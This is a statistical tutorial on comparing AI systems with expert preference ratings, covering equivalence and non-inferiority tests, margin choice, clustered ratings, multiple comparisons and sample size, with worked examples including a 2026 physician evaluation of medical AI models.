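No study of limited size can show that a difference is exactly zero. In 1954, the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann suggested testing instead whether the difference is below the smallest one that matters in practice. Drug researchers later developed this idea into the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST).

Before collecting data, the team chooses an equivalence margin $\Delta$, the largest win margin in either direction that it would consider unimportant. It then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the true win margin is $-\Delta$ or lower, and that it is $+\Delta$ or higher. If $D$ is the observed win margin and SE its standard error, the test statistics are

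$$z_1=\frac{D+\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad z_2=\frac{D-\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

The team can claim equivalence if $z_1$ is at least 1.645 and $z_2$ is at most −1.645, which makes both tests significant at the one-sided 5% level. Rearranging these conditions gives

$$D-1.645\,\mathrm{SE}\ge-\Delta\quad\text{and}\quad D+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}\le\Delta.$$

The left-hand sides are the ends of a 90% interval, so the team can skip the tests and check whether the whole interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

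Using two tests at 5% each keeps the combined error rate to at most about 5%, not 10%, because the true win margin can't be below $-\Delta$ and above $+\Delta$ at once. Suppose E is really 12 points behind B and $\Delta$ is 10. A false claim of equivalence then requires rejecting the first hypothesis, which happens in at most about 5% of studies. The second test can prevent some of those errors but can't add any. A team that uses a 95% interval instead lowers the error rate to 2.5% but needs more data.

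For E, the 90% Bonett–Price interval is −18.5 to +6.8 points, so the study shows neither that E is equivalent to B within 10 points nor that the two differ. Only more comparisons could resolve this.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, describes an imaginary experiment on mood in which differences of less than half a point on a rating scale don't matter. With 15 people in each group, the difference is −0.32 and its 90% interval is −0.99 to +0.35, which is inconclusive. With 200 in each group and the same averages, the interval is −0.50 to −0.14. It just fits inside the limits and excludes zero, so the groups differ by an amount too small to matter.

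Preference results can also show both a significant difference and equivalence. System C had 10 wins, 88 ties and 2 losses against B. An exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.039, and the 90% interval for the win margin is +1.9 to +13.7 points. If the team had chosen an equivalence margin of 15 points, it could say both that experts prefer C and that C is equivalent to B. Anyone who read only the second claim would not know that C won 10 of the 12 comparisons that were not ties.

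### Claiming that a system is no worse

Non-inferiority, the claim that A is no worse than B, requires only the first of the two tests. The lower end of the interval must be above $-\Delta$, but the upper end can be anywhere. In the invented study, A's 90% interval is +3.2 to +28.1 points. With a margin of 10 points, A can be called non-inferior to B but not equivalent to it, because A may be much better. E can be called neither, because its interval starts at −18.5.

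Statisticians disagree about whether to use a two-sided 90% or 95% interval, and *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin* describes recommendations for each. Using 95% instead of 90% halves the error rate, from 5% to 2.5%, but reduces the power by roughly 10%. Either is defensible if the team chooses it in advance. For E, the lower end is −18.5 points with the 90% interval and −21.0 with the 95% interval.

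A high win-or-tie rate doesn't show that a system is at least as good as its competitor, because it counts every tie as a success. In the 2026 physician evaluation of OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5 had a win-or-tie rate of 55.0% against OpenEvidence on accuracy, but it lost three times as often as it won.

The win-or-tie rate that non-inferiority requires depends on the tie rate $t$. Since the win margin is twice the win-or-tie rate minus $(1+t)$, the true win-or-tie rate must exceed

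$$\frac{1+t-\Delta}{2}.$$

With 40% ties and an equivalence margin of 10 points between the win and loss rates, the lower limit for the share of comparisons a system wins or ties is 65%. With 90% ties, it is 90%. A system that never wins, ties 90 times and loses 10 times is exactly at this limit, although an exact sign test favours the other system (p = 0.002). The team also needs the lower end of the confidence interval for this share to be above the limit, so an observed share just above it is not enough.

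### Balance on average and interchangeable outputs

Equivalence between two systems' win margins doesn't mean that their outputs are interchangeable. Consider two studies of 100 comparisons, both with a win margin of zero:

| Wins, ties, losses | 90% interval for the win margin | Comparisons with a preference |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 90, 5 | −5.6 to +5.6 | 10% |
| 50, 0, 50 | −16.3 to +16.3 | 100% |

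Experts in the first study called nearly every comparison a tie, while those in the second always preferred one output but split evenly between the two systems. Because ties score zero, the first study's scores vary less, and its confidence interval is about a third as wide as the second's. With an equivalence margin of 10 points, only the first study establishes equivalence.

More data would let the second pair of systems pass the test without making them interchangeable. With 500 wins and 500 losses, the interval shrinks to ±5.2 points. A buyer could then say that neither system is better overall, but a user given the wrong one for a particular prompt would still get a worse answer. In drug research, *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* makes a similar distinction between average equivalence, which compares two treatment means, and individual equivalence,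 which concerns whether the treatments are exchangeable.

To claim that outputs are interchangeable, a team should also set an upper limit on the share of decided comparisons. In the first study that share is 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 5.5% to 17.4%, so the claim would hold for a limit of 20% but not 15%.

A low share of ties is weaker evidence that two systems differ than a high share is that they are equally good, because people sometimes state a preference between identical things. The team can check for this by showing the same experts the same pairs again with the positions swapped. Experts who were guessing will choose the same output only about half the time.

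Splitting ties evenly between the systems turns 5 wins, 90 ties and 5 losses into 50 wins and 50 losses, which makes a result that is mostly ties look the same as evenly divided preferences. Castura notes that the ASTM guide for advertising claims has redistributed "no preference" answers for equivalence claims as well as superiority claims. With the counts above, a company that split its ties evenly would make its interval about three times as wide and hide the best evidence that people don't mind which product they get.

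### How to choose the equivalence margin

In *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, Axelsson (2025) finds no rule of thumb that works for every trial, but describes several ways to justify a margin. These methods need some adapting for preference data.

The most direct way to set the threshold is to ask what loss would be acceptable in return for the new system's advantages. A win margin of −10 points means that, out of every 100 prompts, experts prefer the old system's answer on ten more prompts than they prefer the new one's. A company drafting routine emails might accept that loss to halve its costs, while a hospital might not. The people who will live with the decision should answer this question before the study.

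Another approach starts from the smallest difference that people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100 mm scale for lower back pain, on which patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" at a difference of 9 mm. Axelsson warns that such a threshold applies to one person and may be wrong for a group average. Preference data have the same problem. An expert who calls a tie has judged the difference between two answers unimportant, but a team can't infer from that how large an average imbalance to tolerate.

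The definition of a tie can also include a threshold for individual comparisons. *An IPCW adjusted Win Statistics Approach in Clinical Trials Incorporating Equivalence Margins* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares patients' survival times and counts a tie if they differ by no more than a chosen amount. The paper calls this amount an equivalence margin too, although it applies to each pair of patients and not to the overall result.

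Combining a strict definition of a win with a wide equivalence margin can hide a clear difference. In the physician evaluation, when only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's average accuracy lead over its rivals was 9.6 points, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 13.9. An equivalence margin of 15 points would then make OpenEvidence "equivalent" to them. Under the main definition of a win, the interval lay entirely above 15.

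A team can also set the margin using a comparison with a clearly worse system. Drug trials often cap the margin at half the smallest plausible benefit of the standard treatment over a placebo. Suppose experts prefer B to a basic chatbot by 40 points, with a 95% interval of 30 to 50. The smallest plausible benefit is 30 points, so the margin for replacing B should be at most 15. This is only a rough guide, because subtracting B's lead over the new system from its lead over the chatbot doesn't necessarily give the new system's lead over the chatbot. It is safer to compare the new system with the chatbot directly.

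Finally, the margin should be consistent with what the field treats as progress. Axelsson points out that it would be irrational to call a difference noteworthy when one treatment beats another but unimportant when the goal is to show equivalence. A company that advertises a 6-point lead over a rival's model can't reasonably use a 10-point equivalence margin for its own cheaper model.

In practice, budgets often decide the equivalence margin. *Equivalence Tests* notes that in psychology, feasibility is often the strongest influence on the effect sizes that researchers can examine. With 100 comparisons and 40% ties, even an exact draw of 30 wins to 30 losses has a 90% interval of ±12.7 points, so no such study could establish equivalence within 10 points. Widening the margin to 15 would make equivalence possible to establish, but a limited budget is no reason to think users would consider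 a 15-point difference unimportant.

### Is every margin arbitrary?

A critic can object that all of these methods depend on someone's judgment, and that a different judgment would reverse the conclusion. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* notes that what counts as an important difference may vary widely between patients and clinicians. Regulators have also rejected margins after the trials were finished. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021) describes two trials of ximelagatran, a proposed replacement for the blood thinner warfarin. The margin was a difference of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and similar events, and both trials met it. An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then judged the margin too generous and had concerns about liver damage, and the agency refused to approve the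 drug.

No margin is right for everyone, but a team that states no margin and replaces system B with system E after a non-significant result has still accepted some possible loss, without saying how much. Readers can dispute a margin if it is stated, and they can apply their own if the interval is published.

The stronger reason to fix a margin in advance is that otherwise a team can always claim equivalence. Campbell and Gustafson consider a researcher who calculates the 90% interval first and then picks the smallest margin that contains it. If the interval is −0.2 to 0.5, the margin becomes 0.51. The researcher can then claim equivalence even if the systems really differ by more than the chosen margin. For A, the same method would give a margin of just over 28 points.

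Some changes made after the data arrive are more harmful than others. European drug regulators gave the example of a new formulation that has to deliver between 80% and 125% as much of a drug as the old one. Researchers are allowed to report a narrower range if their 90% confidence interval is 90% to 115%, but they are not allowed to widen the limits to fit an interval of 75% to 120%. Campbell and Gustafson question even reporting the narrower range, because allowing it encourages researchers to start with the widest margin they can get away with.

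Choosing a margin late is less risky in a field that already has a standard one. The makers of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, failed to show that it was better than another treatment and had set no margin for non-inferiority. The FDA's statistical reviewer still accepted that it was non-inferior because the result met the usual margin for insulins. AI preference studies have no comparable standard, so researchers need to state and justify their margins in the study plan.

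### Careless ratings make systems look equal

Poor ratings can make two systems look more alike, which helps a team that wants to show equivalence and usually hurts one that wants to show a preference. Axelsson makes this point about treatments, whose differences can be "washed out" if therapists deliver them badly. In a preference study, if half the ratings are coin flips between the two outputs, a true lead of 20 points shrinks to 10 on average. If hurried experts click "about equal" on that half instead, the lead shrinks by the same amount and the interval becomes narrower.

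An equivalence study needs evidence that its evaluators could have detected a difference. Organisers can include some pairs in which one answer contains a serious error. If the evaluators often miss the error, their ties between the real systems are weak evidence that the systems are equally good.

Repeated non-inferiority claims can also hide a gradual decline. A company might replace its model every year with a cheaper one that is non-inferior to the last, and end up with a model much worse than the first. For this reason, Axelsson recommends a conservative choice of comparator. For the company, that means keeping the original model in the comparison.

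### The physician evaluation of June 2026

The evaluation of OpenEvidence is useful for testing these ideas because it reports both large leads and an apparent draw. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users. An AI model had lightly reworded these questions to protect privacy. The physicians made another 389 comparisons on 187 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's public medical benchmark. Each physician received up to 18 questions and judged every pair of answers on five qualities: accuracy, usefulness for clinical care, quality of sources, completeness and ease of verification.

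Of the 149 physicians, 100 saw answers without citations, and the main analysis used only their ratings of the OpenEvidence questions. For each system, the analysts calculated an average win margin against the other three, giving each opponent equal weight. The results, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

| Quality | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
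| Accuracy | +24.7 (18.4 to 30.8) | −21.1 (−29.1 to −13.3) | −1.5 (−9.3 to 6.3) | −2.1 (−9.5 to 5.3) |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 (21.5 to 37.4) | −19.4 (−30.8 to −8.5) | −13.7 (−23.9 to −3.5) | +3.5 (−7.0 to 14.1) |
| Source quality | +38.8 (31.7 to 45.8) | −22.1 (−32.4 to −12.1) | −14.1 (−23.7 to −4.6) | −2.7 (−12.1 to 6.4) |
| Completeness | +30.9 (23.0 to 38.6) | −30.2 (−39.6 to −20.7) | −3.8 (−13.3 to 5.7) | +3.1 (−7.0 to 12.9) |
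| Verifiability | +26.2 (19.5 to 32.8) | −18.0 (−26.4 to −9.7) | −8.6 (−16.6 to −0.6) | +0.5 (−7.3 to 8.1) |

All five of OpenEvidence's leads had p-values below 0.001. Its accuracy lead was smaller on the HealthBench questions, at 14.1 points, with an interval of 3.3 to 25.3. Across both groups of physicians, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 35.9 points when its answer was longer and by 17.2 points when it was shorter.

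None of the study's authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company's staff helped design the data collection and ran it. The statistician who analyzed the data did not know which system was which. Of the physicians who finished, 78 (52%) used OpenEvidence, while the company estimates, in a figure quoted by Spichak, that 40% of physicians do.

### Were Claude and Gemini equally accurate?

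Claude and Gemini both have average accuracy margins close to zero, with intervals within ±10 points. This doesn't show that either model is equivalent to any particular rival, because the average includes a much stronger opponent, OpenEvidence, and a weaker one, GPT-5.5. Losses to OpenEvidence can cancel out wins over GPT-5.5.

Their direct comparisons are more informative. The researchers describe the two models as near parity on accuracy, because physicians preferred one in 28.5% of comparisons and the other in 26.4%, with ties in the rest. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of comparisons, which a reader can work out from the percentages. The smallest sample that produces both figures is 144, with 41 wins, 65 ties and 38 losses, and the next smallest is 193.

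The published totals suggest that Claude and Gemini were compared 144 times. OpenEvidence was in 742 of the 1,156 comparisons, which leaves 414 for the three pairs of general-purpose models, an average of 138 per pair. If 144 of those were between Claude and Gemini, the totals also imply 238 comparisons between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5. Out of 238, 107 wins and 35 losses match the 45.0% and 14.7% reported for that pair. A sample of 193 for Claude and Gemini would fit if the percentages included the HealthBench questions. The public ratings can be used to check the sample size.

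With 144 comparisons, the difference is 2.1 points. The 95% Bonett–Price interval is −10.0 to +14.1 and the 90% interval is −8.1 to +12.2. The table shows which equivalence margins the result would satisfy. It also gives the probability that the true difference is within each margin, from a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior:

| Equivalence margin | Larger of the two TOST p-values | Equivalent at the 5% level? | Probability that the true difference is within the margin |
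|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 0.32 | No | 56% |
| ±10 points | 0.10 | No | 88% |
| ±15 points | 0.02 | Yes | 98% |

The models are probably within 10 points of each other, but the study doesn't establish this at the usual standard. With 193 comparisons, the 90% interval would be −6.7 to +10.8, which still extends beyond 10 points. These calculations treat the comparisons as independent, although many physicians rated several pairs.

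A margin of 15 points would be hard to defend here. The researchers support OpenEvidence's advantage with the HealthBench results, where it led by 14.1 points in accuracy. If that lead matters, a gap of nearly the same size between Claude and Gemini would matter too. Choosing 12.2 points because the interval ends there would be worse. Even if the two models were equal, a second study of the same size would have only about a one in four chance of meeting that margin.

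"Near parity" fairly describes the observed accuracy ratings, but it doesn't mean a hospital could use either model and get the same result. Physicians had a preference on accuracy in 55% of the comparisons. On clinical utility, Claude's average margin was −13.7 points and Gemini's was +3.5, so the two may well differ in how useful physicians find them.

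## What if the same expert rates many answers?

The standard errors above assume that comparisons are independent, as in the invented study, where 100 experts each judged one prompt. Few teams can recruit that many experts. If five experts rate 20 prompts each, one who likes short answers will repeatedly favour the more concise system, and those errors add up instead of cancelling.

Prompts can cause the same problem. If several experts rate the same pair of answers, a prompt that happens to suit A gives it several wins. Several pairs of outputs generated from one prompt also share that prompt's difficulty. Statisticians call a group of ratings that share an expert or a prompt a cluster.

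### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the correlation between two ratings from the same cluster. It equals the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between clusters and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within them. At zero, ratings from one expert are no more alike than ratings from different experts. At one, each expert gives the same verdict every time.

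Even a value of 0.1 implies real disagreement among experts. Given A's overall record, it means individual experts' long-run win margins have a standard deviation of 24 points. One expert might prefer A by 40 points while another prefers B by 8.

Suppose each expert gives $m$ ratings, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the expert's total is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$:

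$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of the average. The effective sample size is the number of ratings divided by the design effect. With 20 ratings per expert and $\rho=0.1$, the design effect is $1+19\times0.1=2.9$, so 100 ratings give about as much information as 34 independent ones. The standard error of A's margin rises from 7.6 to 12.9 points, and the interval becomes 16 ± 25 points, or −9 to +41.

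The same 100 ratings are worth much more when more experts share the work:

| Experts × ratings each | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval for A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 16 ± 15 |
| 50 × 2 | 1.1 | 91 | 16 ± 16 |
| 25 × 4 | 1.3 | 77 | 16 ± 17 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.9 | 53 | 16 ± 20 |
| 5 × 20 | 2.9 | 34 | 16 ± 25 |

Asking the same five experts for more ratings soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of experts divided by $\rho$, which is 50 here. Even 500 ratings would give an effective sample size of only 46. An interval that ignores the dependence would keep shrinking as ratings were added, and would contain the true margin in about 75% of studies with 20 ratings per expert and about 45% with 100. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026)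 found the same pattern with AI judges. When an analysis ignores the variation between judge models and prompts, the coverage of its 95% intervals falls as the data grow.

The size of $\rho$ depends on what the clusters are. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0.00 and 0.20. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured about 0.74 for mathematics questions made from the same template, which differ only in details such as the numbers. For programming tasks from the same code repository, the median was 0.034.

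### Correcting the interval

Suppose the invented study's counts came from five experts who each judged 20 different prompts:

| Expert | Wins | Ties | Losses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | +50 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | +40 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 5 | +10 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | −20 |

The simplest remedy is to calculate one margin per expert and treat the five margins as five observations. Their average is 16 points, with a standard error of 12.9. Because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread, the analyst replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78, from Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The interval is −19.8 to +51.8 points.

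This interval is wider than the ±25 points from the design effect, which assumed $\rho$ was exactly 0.1. The five experts' data give an estimate of about 0.1, but the approximate 95% interval for $\rho$ runs from zero to 0.55. The t-distribution allows for that uncertainty.

If prompts are the clusters, the analyst can average the scores for each prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this when a model answers each question several times, and warns that treating all the answers as independent gives the wrong standard error. But averaging by prompt doesn't help when the same few experts rate every prompt, because their tastes affect every average.

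Cluster-robust standard errors keep the individual ratings but add up the errors within each cluster before squaring them. If $s_{ic}$ is the score of rating $i$ in cluster $c$ and $\bar s$ the overall average, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1N\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i(s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The clustered standard error is larger when errors within a cluster point the same way and smaller when they cancel. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error.

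A bootstrap can resample whole experts with all their ratings, just as it can resample whole conversations. If experts and prompts both repeat, the analyst can resample both and keep the ratings that the sampled experts gave on the sampled prompts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters.

With only five experts, the cluster-robust formula and the bootstrap both give intervals that are too narrow:

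| Method | 95% interval for A's margin |
|---|---|
| Ignore the experts | +1.1 to +30.9 |
| Resample whole experts | −6 to +38 |
| Cluster-robust error with 1.96 | −6.6 to +38.6 |
| One average per expert, t-distribution | −19.8 to +51.8 |

Qiu measured this problem by drawing small test sets from two benchmarks and checking how often the interval contained the full benchmark's score. For 100 mathematics questions, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For 40 programming tasks, intervals from resampling whole repositories contained it 82% of the time with four repositories, 53% with two and never with one. These clusters were sources of questions rather than experts, but resampling experts has the same weakness, because a handful of clusters is too few to estimate how much clusters vary.

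Qiu estimates $\rho$ from earlier data and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage for ordinary accuracy scores to 93–98%, even with a single repository. A team that has run preference studies before could do the same, as long as the earlier experts and systems resemble the new ones. Qiu warns that a value of $\rho$ estimated for one model may not suit another.

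A permutation test is another option for small studies. In simulated clinical trials with 20 clusters, Fang and colleagues found that tests based on re-randomising the clusters controlled false positives most reliably. For preferences, the analyst can swap A and B in all of an expert's ratings at once and count how many of the possible combinations of swaps give a lead at least as large as the observed one. Five experts allow 32 combinations, and 12 of them give a lead that large, so the p-value is 12/32, or 0.38. Even if all five experts favoured A, the p-value could not fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, so a significant result at the 5% level requires at least six experts.

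### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the effects of experts and prompts together. *How Far Are We?* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts in mathematical modelling, writes out the standard version for several raters scoring the same items:

$$Y_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

For preference data, $Y_{ij}$ is the score of +1, 0 or −1 that expert $j$ gives on prompt $i$, and $\mu$ is the win margin. The model treats the prompt effects $\alpha_i$ and the expert effects $\beta_j$ as random draws from larger populations, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. If $k$ experts all rate the same $n$ prompts, the variance of the average score is

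$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nk}.$$

More prompts don't reduce the middle term at all. Only more experts do.

Mixed models are most useful when the data are untidy, for instance when some experts rate far more prompts than others. An ordinal version can treat wins, ties and losses as ordered categories instead of numbers. But the model must estimate $\sigma_\beta^2$ from only the experts who took part. With five experts, 20 ratings each and a true $\rho$ of 0.1, the estimate will be zero in about one study in eight. The software then reports almost the same narrow interval as an analysis that ignores the experts, and a reader may take this as proof that the experts agreed.

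### These experts or experts in general?

The right interval depends on whether the conclusion is about these five experts or about experts in general. A clinic that wants to know which system its own five doctors will prefer on future prompts can treat the doctors as fixed, so only the variation within each doctor's ratings matters. The interval is then +1.7 to +30.3 points, which gives the clinic some evidence for A. A company that wants to say "doctors prefer A" needs to treat the five as a sample of doctors. This widens the interval to −19.8 to +51.8 points, so the company has very little evidence for its claim.

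In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audit their own benchmark and show how much the choice of sample matters. Eight language models summarised the emotion of sentences in emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers scored every model from 1 to 5 on 290 sentences. The usual test averages the three scores for each sentence and treats the sentences as the sample. Under that test, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as the sample, no pair did.

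The raters' average scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.35, but generosity alone can't explain this result. A generous rater gives both systems in a pair higher scores, so the generosity cancels in the difference, as it does when an expert picks the better answer. A rater's taste for particular systems doesn't cancel. One rater's ranking of the models closely followed how many emojis each produced, and another's did not. All three raters agreed on which model was better in only 5 of the 28 pairs, and removing one rater could move Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first or last.

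Their published variance figures imply a $\rho$ of just under 0.1 for the difference between two models' scores. With 290 sentences per rater, 870 scored differences then give little more information than 30 independent ones would. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters on the same sentences, and that no number of sentences would be enough with three raters. Even 27 may be too few, since the models' averages differed by less than we would expect from the raters' disagreement alone.

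A test with three raters can detect only large and very consistent differences, so the audit doesn't show that the eight models are equally good.

### Majority votes

Teams that collect several ratings per prompt often replace them with the majority verdict. This does leave one observation per prompt, but it also changes what the study estimates. Suppose three experts judge each prompt independently, and each has a 38% chance of choosing A, a 40% chance of calling a tie and a 22% chance of choosing B. If the analyst also records a tie when all three disagree, the results change as follows:

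| | Single ratings | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 38% | 32% |
| Ties | 40% | 55% |
| Losses | 22% | 12% |
| Win margin | +16 points | +20 points |
| Decided win rate | 63% | 72% |

The experts' opinions are identical in both columns, but the vote enlarges A's lead and produces many more ties. A very large panel that took the most common verdict would call every prompt a tie, because a tie is the most likely verdict, at 40%, even though far more experts prefer A than B. The distortion is smaller when experts largely agree on each prompt, and disappears if they agree completely.

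Taking a majority vote on each prompt changes the measurement from how often an individual expert prefers A to how often a panel does. The panel's preference is the right measure if a committee will make the real decisions, but users usually read answers alone. Averaging the experts' scores for each prompt also gives one observation per prompt, and it keeps the original margin.

Zhang and colleagues object to majority labels because these labels don't show whether a prompt was ambiguous or a rater was biased. Their model instead estimates how each rater tends to misreport wins, ties and losses. It assumes that a rater's habits stay the same across prompts, which may not hold for specialists working at the edge of their field.

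### More prompts or more experts per prompt?

With a fixed budget, a team can collect one rating on each of many prompts or several ratings on each of a few. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice for tests that compare two models' outputs with human labels. They fitted the simulator to real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive text and tweets about jobs. One simulated model matched the human raters and the other was a slightly corrupted copy. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a test could tell the two apart:

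| Ratings data | Matching the majority label: budget (raters per item) | Matching the full spread of opinion: budget (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive text | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

One or two raters per item worked best for the majority label in four of the five cases. Measuring the spread of opinion took dozens or hundreds of raters per item, since one rating can't show how much people disagree.

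The simulation assumed that each item had different raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption by resampling real data in which the same people rated many items. In the chatbot safety data, where all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, accounting for the shared raters raised the p-value for majority-label accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045 at 5,000 ratings. In the toxicity data, where the same raters judged batches of 20 comments, a team that treated raters as independent would have planned for 500 ratings, when it needed 2,500 to find a significant difference.

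For estimating a win margin, which is a plain average, one rating per prompt is best unless prompts are expensive to write or the team wants to study disagreement itself. If $K$ different experts rate each prompt, the design effect is $1+(K-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between ratings of the same prompt. At $\rho=0.2$, 100 ratings are equivalent to 100 independent ones with one expert per prompt, 56 with five and 36 with ten. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt, who found that large budgets can favour labelling new items over relabelling old ones in some binary comparisons. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) advises that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item, but this is poor advice for estimating a win margin.

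Using a special strategy to choose among types of prompt rarely helps much either. Lee proves that when all types are about equally informative, no strategy does much better than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is. A team with a small budget should therefore recruit as many experts as it can and give them different prompts. It can assign a few prompts to two experts to check how much they agree.

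### Several qualities or systems at once

Experts often judge accuracy, completeness and other qualities separately, and studies often include more than two systems. Four systems make six pairs, so comparing every pair on five qualities takes 30 tests. If no real differences existed, an average of 1.5 of those tests would be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%.

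Holm's procedure keeps that chance at 5% or below, however the tests are related. The analyst sorts the $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first one that is above its threshold. Suppose the invented study had also asked about four specific qualities:

| Question | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
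|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
| Sources | 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | No, stop here |
| Overall preference | 0.040 | – | No |
| Clarity | 0.300 | – | No |

Four of these results would be significant without a correction, and two remain significant with it. To see why the procedure works, suppose three of the five differences don't exist. At most two tests can come before the first of these three, so its threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three p-values falls below 0.05/3 is at most 5%.

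The correction must cover every test the team ran. *evalci* therefore applies it to all pairs of models, so that users can't correct only the comparisons that look promising. The intervals must also be wider, and Arawjo's package widens them automatically when it compares several systems. A simple way to cover five questions together is to use a 99% interval for each. If the 100 ratings are independent, the 99% interval for A's margin is −3.5 to +35.5 points.

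The alternative is to name one primary outcome before the study begins. If that is overall preference, its p-value of 0.040 needs no correction, and the team reports the other four questions as secondary results that need confirmation. This suits a study meant to inform one decision, and it preserves power when few experts are available. Holm's procedure is better when a difference on any of several qualities would count as a finding. Strong results stay significant with either method, as all five of OpenEvidence's leads in the physician evaluation would.

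Neither method corrects for dependence between ratings. In the emoji study, Holm's procedure only reduced the number of significant pairs from 19 to 13, because the p-values it started from treated 290 observations from three people as independent. The analyst has to account for repeated experts and prompts before correcting for the number of tests.

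## How many comparisons are needed?

The number depends on what the team wants to claim. If 40% of comparisons end in ties, a team needs about 230 comparisons to measure the win margin to within 10 points. It needs about 246 for a 90% chance of detecting a preference as strong as A's in the invented study, and about 650 for a 90% chance of showing that two equally preferred systems are equivalent within 10 points. These figures assume independent comparisons, so if each expert rates several prompts, the team has to multiply the figures by the design effect.

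### Measuring the win margin precisely

When two systems are close, the variance of the win margin is roughly $(1-t)/N$, where $t$ is the tie rate and $N$ the number of comparisons. The half-width of the 95% interval, which is the distance from the estimate to either end, is therefore

$$h=1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{N}}.$$

| Comparisons | No ties | 20% ties | 40% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±35.8 points | ±32.0 | ±27.7 |
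| 50 | ±27.7 | ±24.8 | ±21.5 |
| 100 | ±19.6 | ±17.5 | ±15.2 |
| 200 | ±13.9 | ±12.4 | ±10.7 |
| 500 | ±8.8 | ±7.8 | ±6.8 |

If wins and losses are equally likely and a fraction $t$ of comparisons are ties, a 95% interval of $\pm h$ for the win rate minus the loss rate takes about $N = 3.84(1-t)/h^2$ comparisons. An interval of ±10 points therefore takes about 384 comparisons with no ties and 230 with 40% ties. An interval of ±5 points takes four times as many. For the same number of comparisons, the half-credit win rate has half-widths that are half as large.

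If a team plans for precision, 384 comparisons are enough for a margin of ±10 points, and the team doesn't have to guess the tie rate or how far apart the systems are.

### Detecting a preference

To plan a test, a team has to decide how large a preference it wants to be able to detect. Lee gives a formula for the number of decided comparisons, $n$, which follows from the large-sample sign test. If wins and losses are equally likely, the decided win rate has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$, and a result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For 90% power, the true rate must be another 1.28 standard errors beyond that threshold, because 90% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.28 standard errors below its centre. If $\delta$ is the true decided win rate minus one half, then

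$$\delta=(1.96+1.28)\,\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\delta^2}\approx\frac{2.63}{\delta^2}.$$

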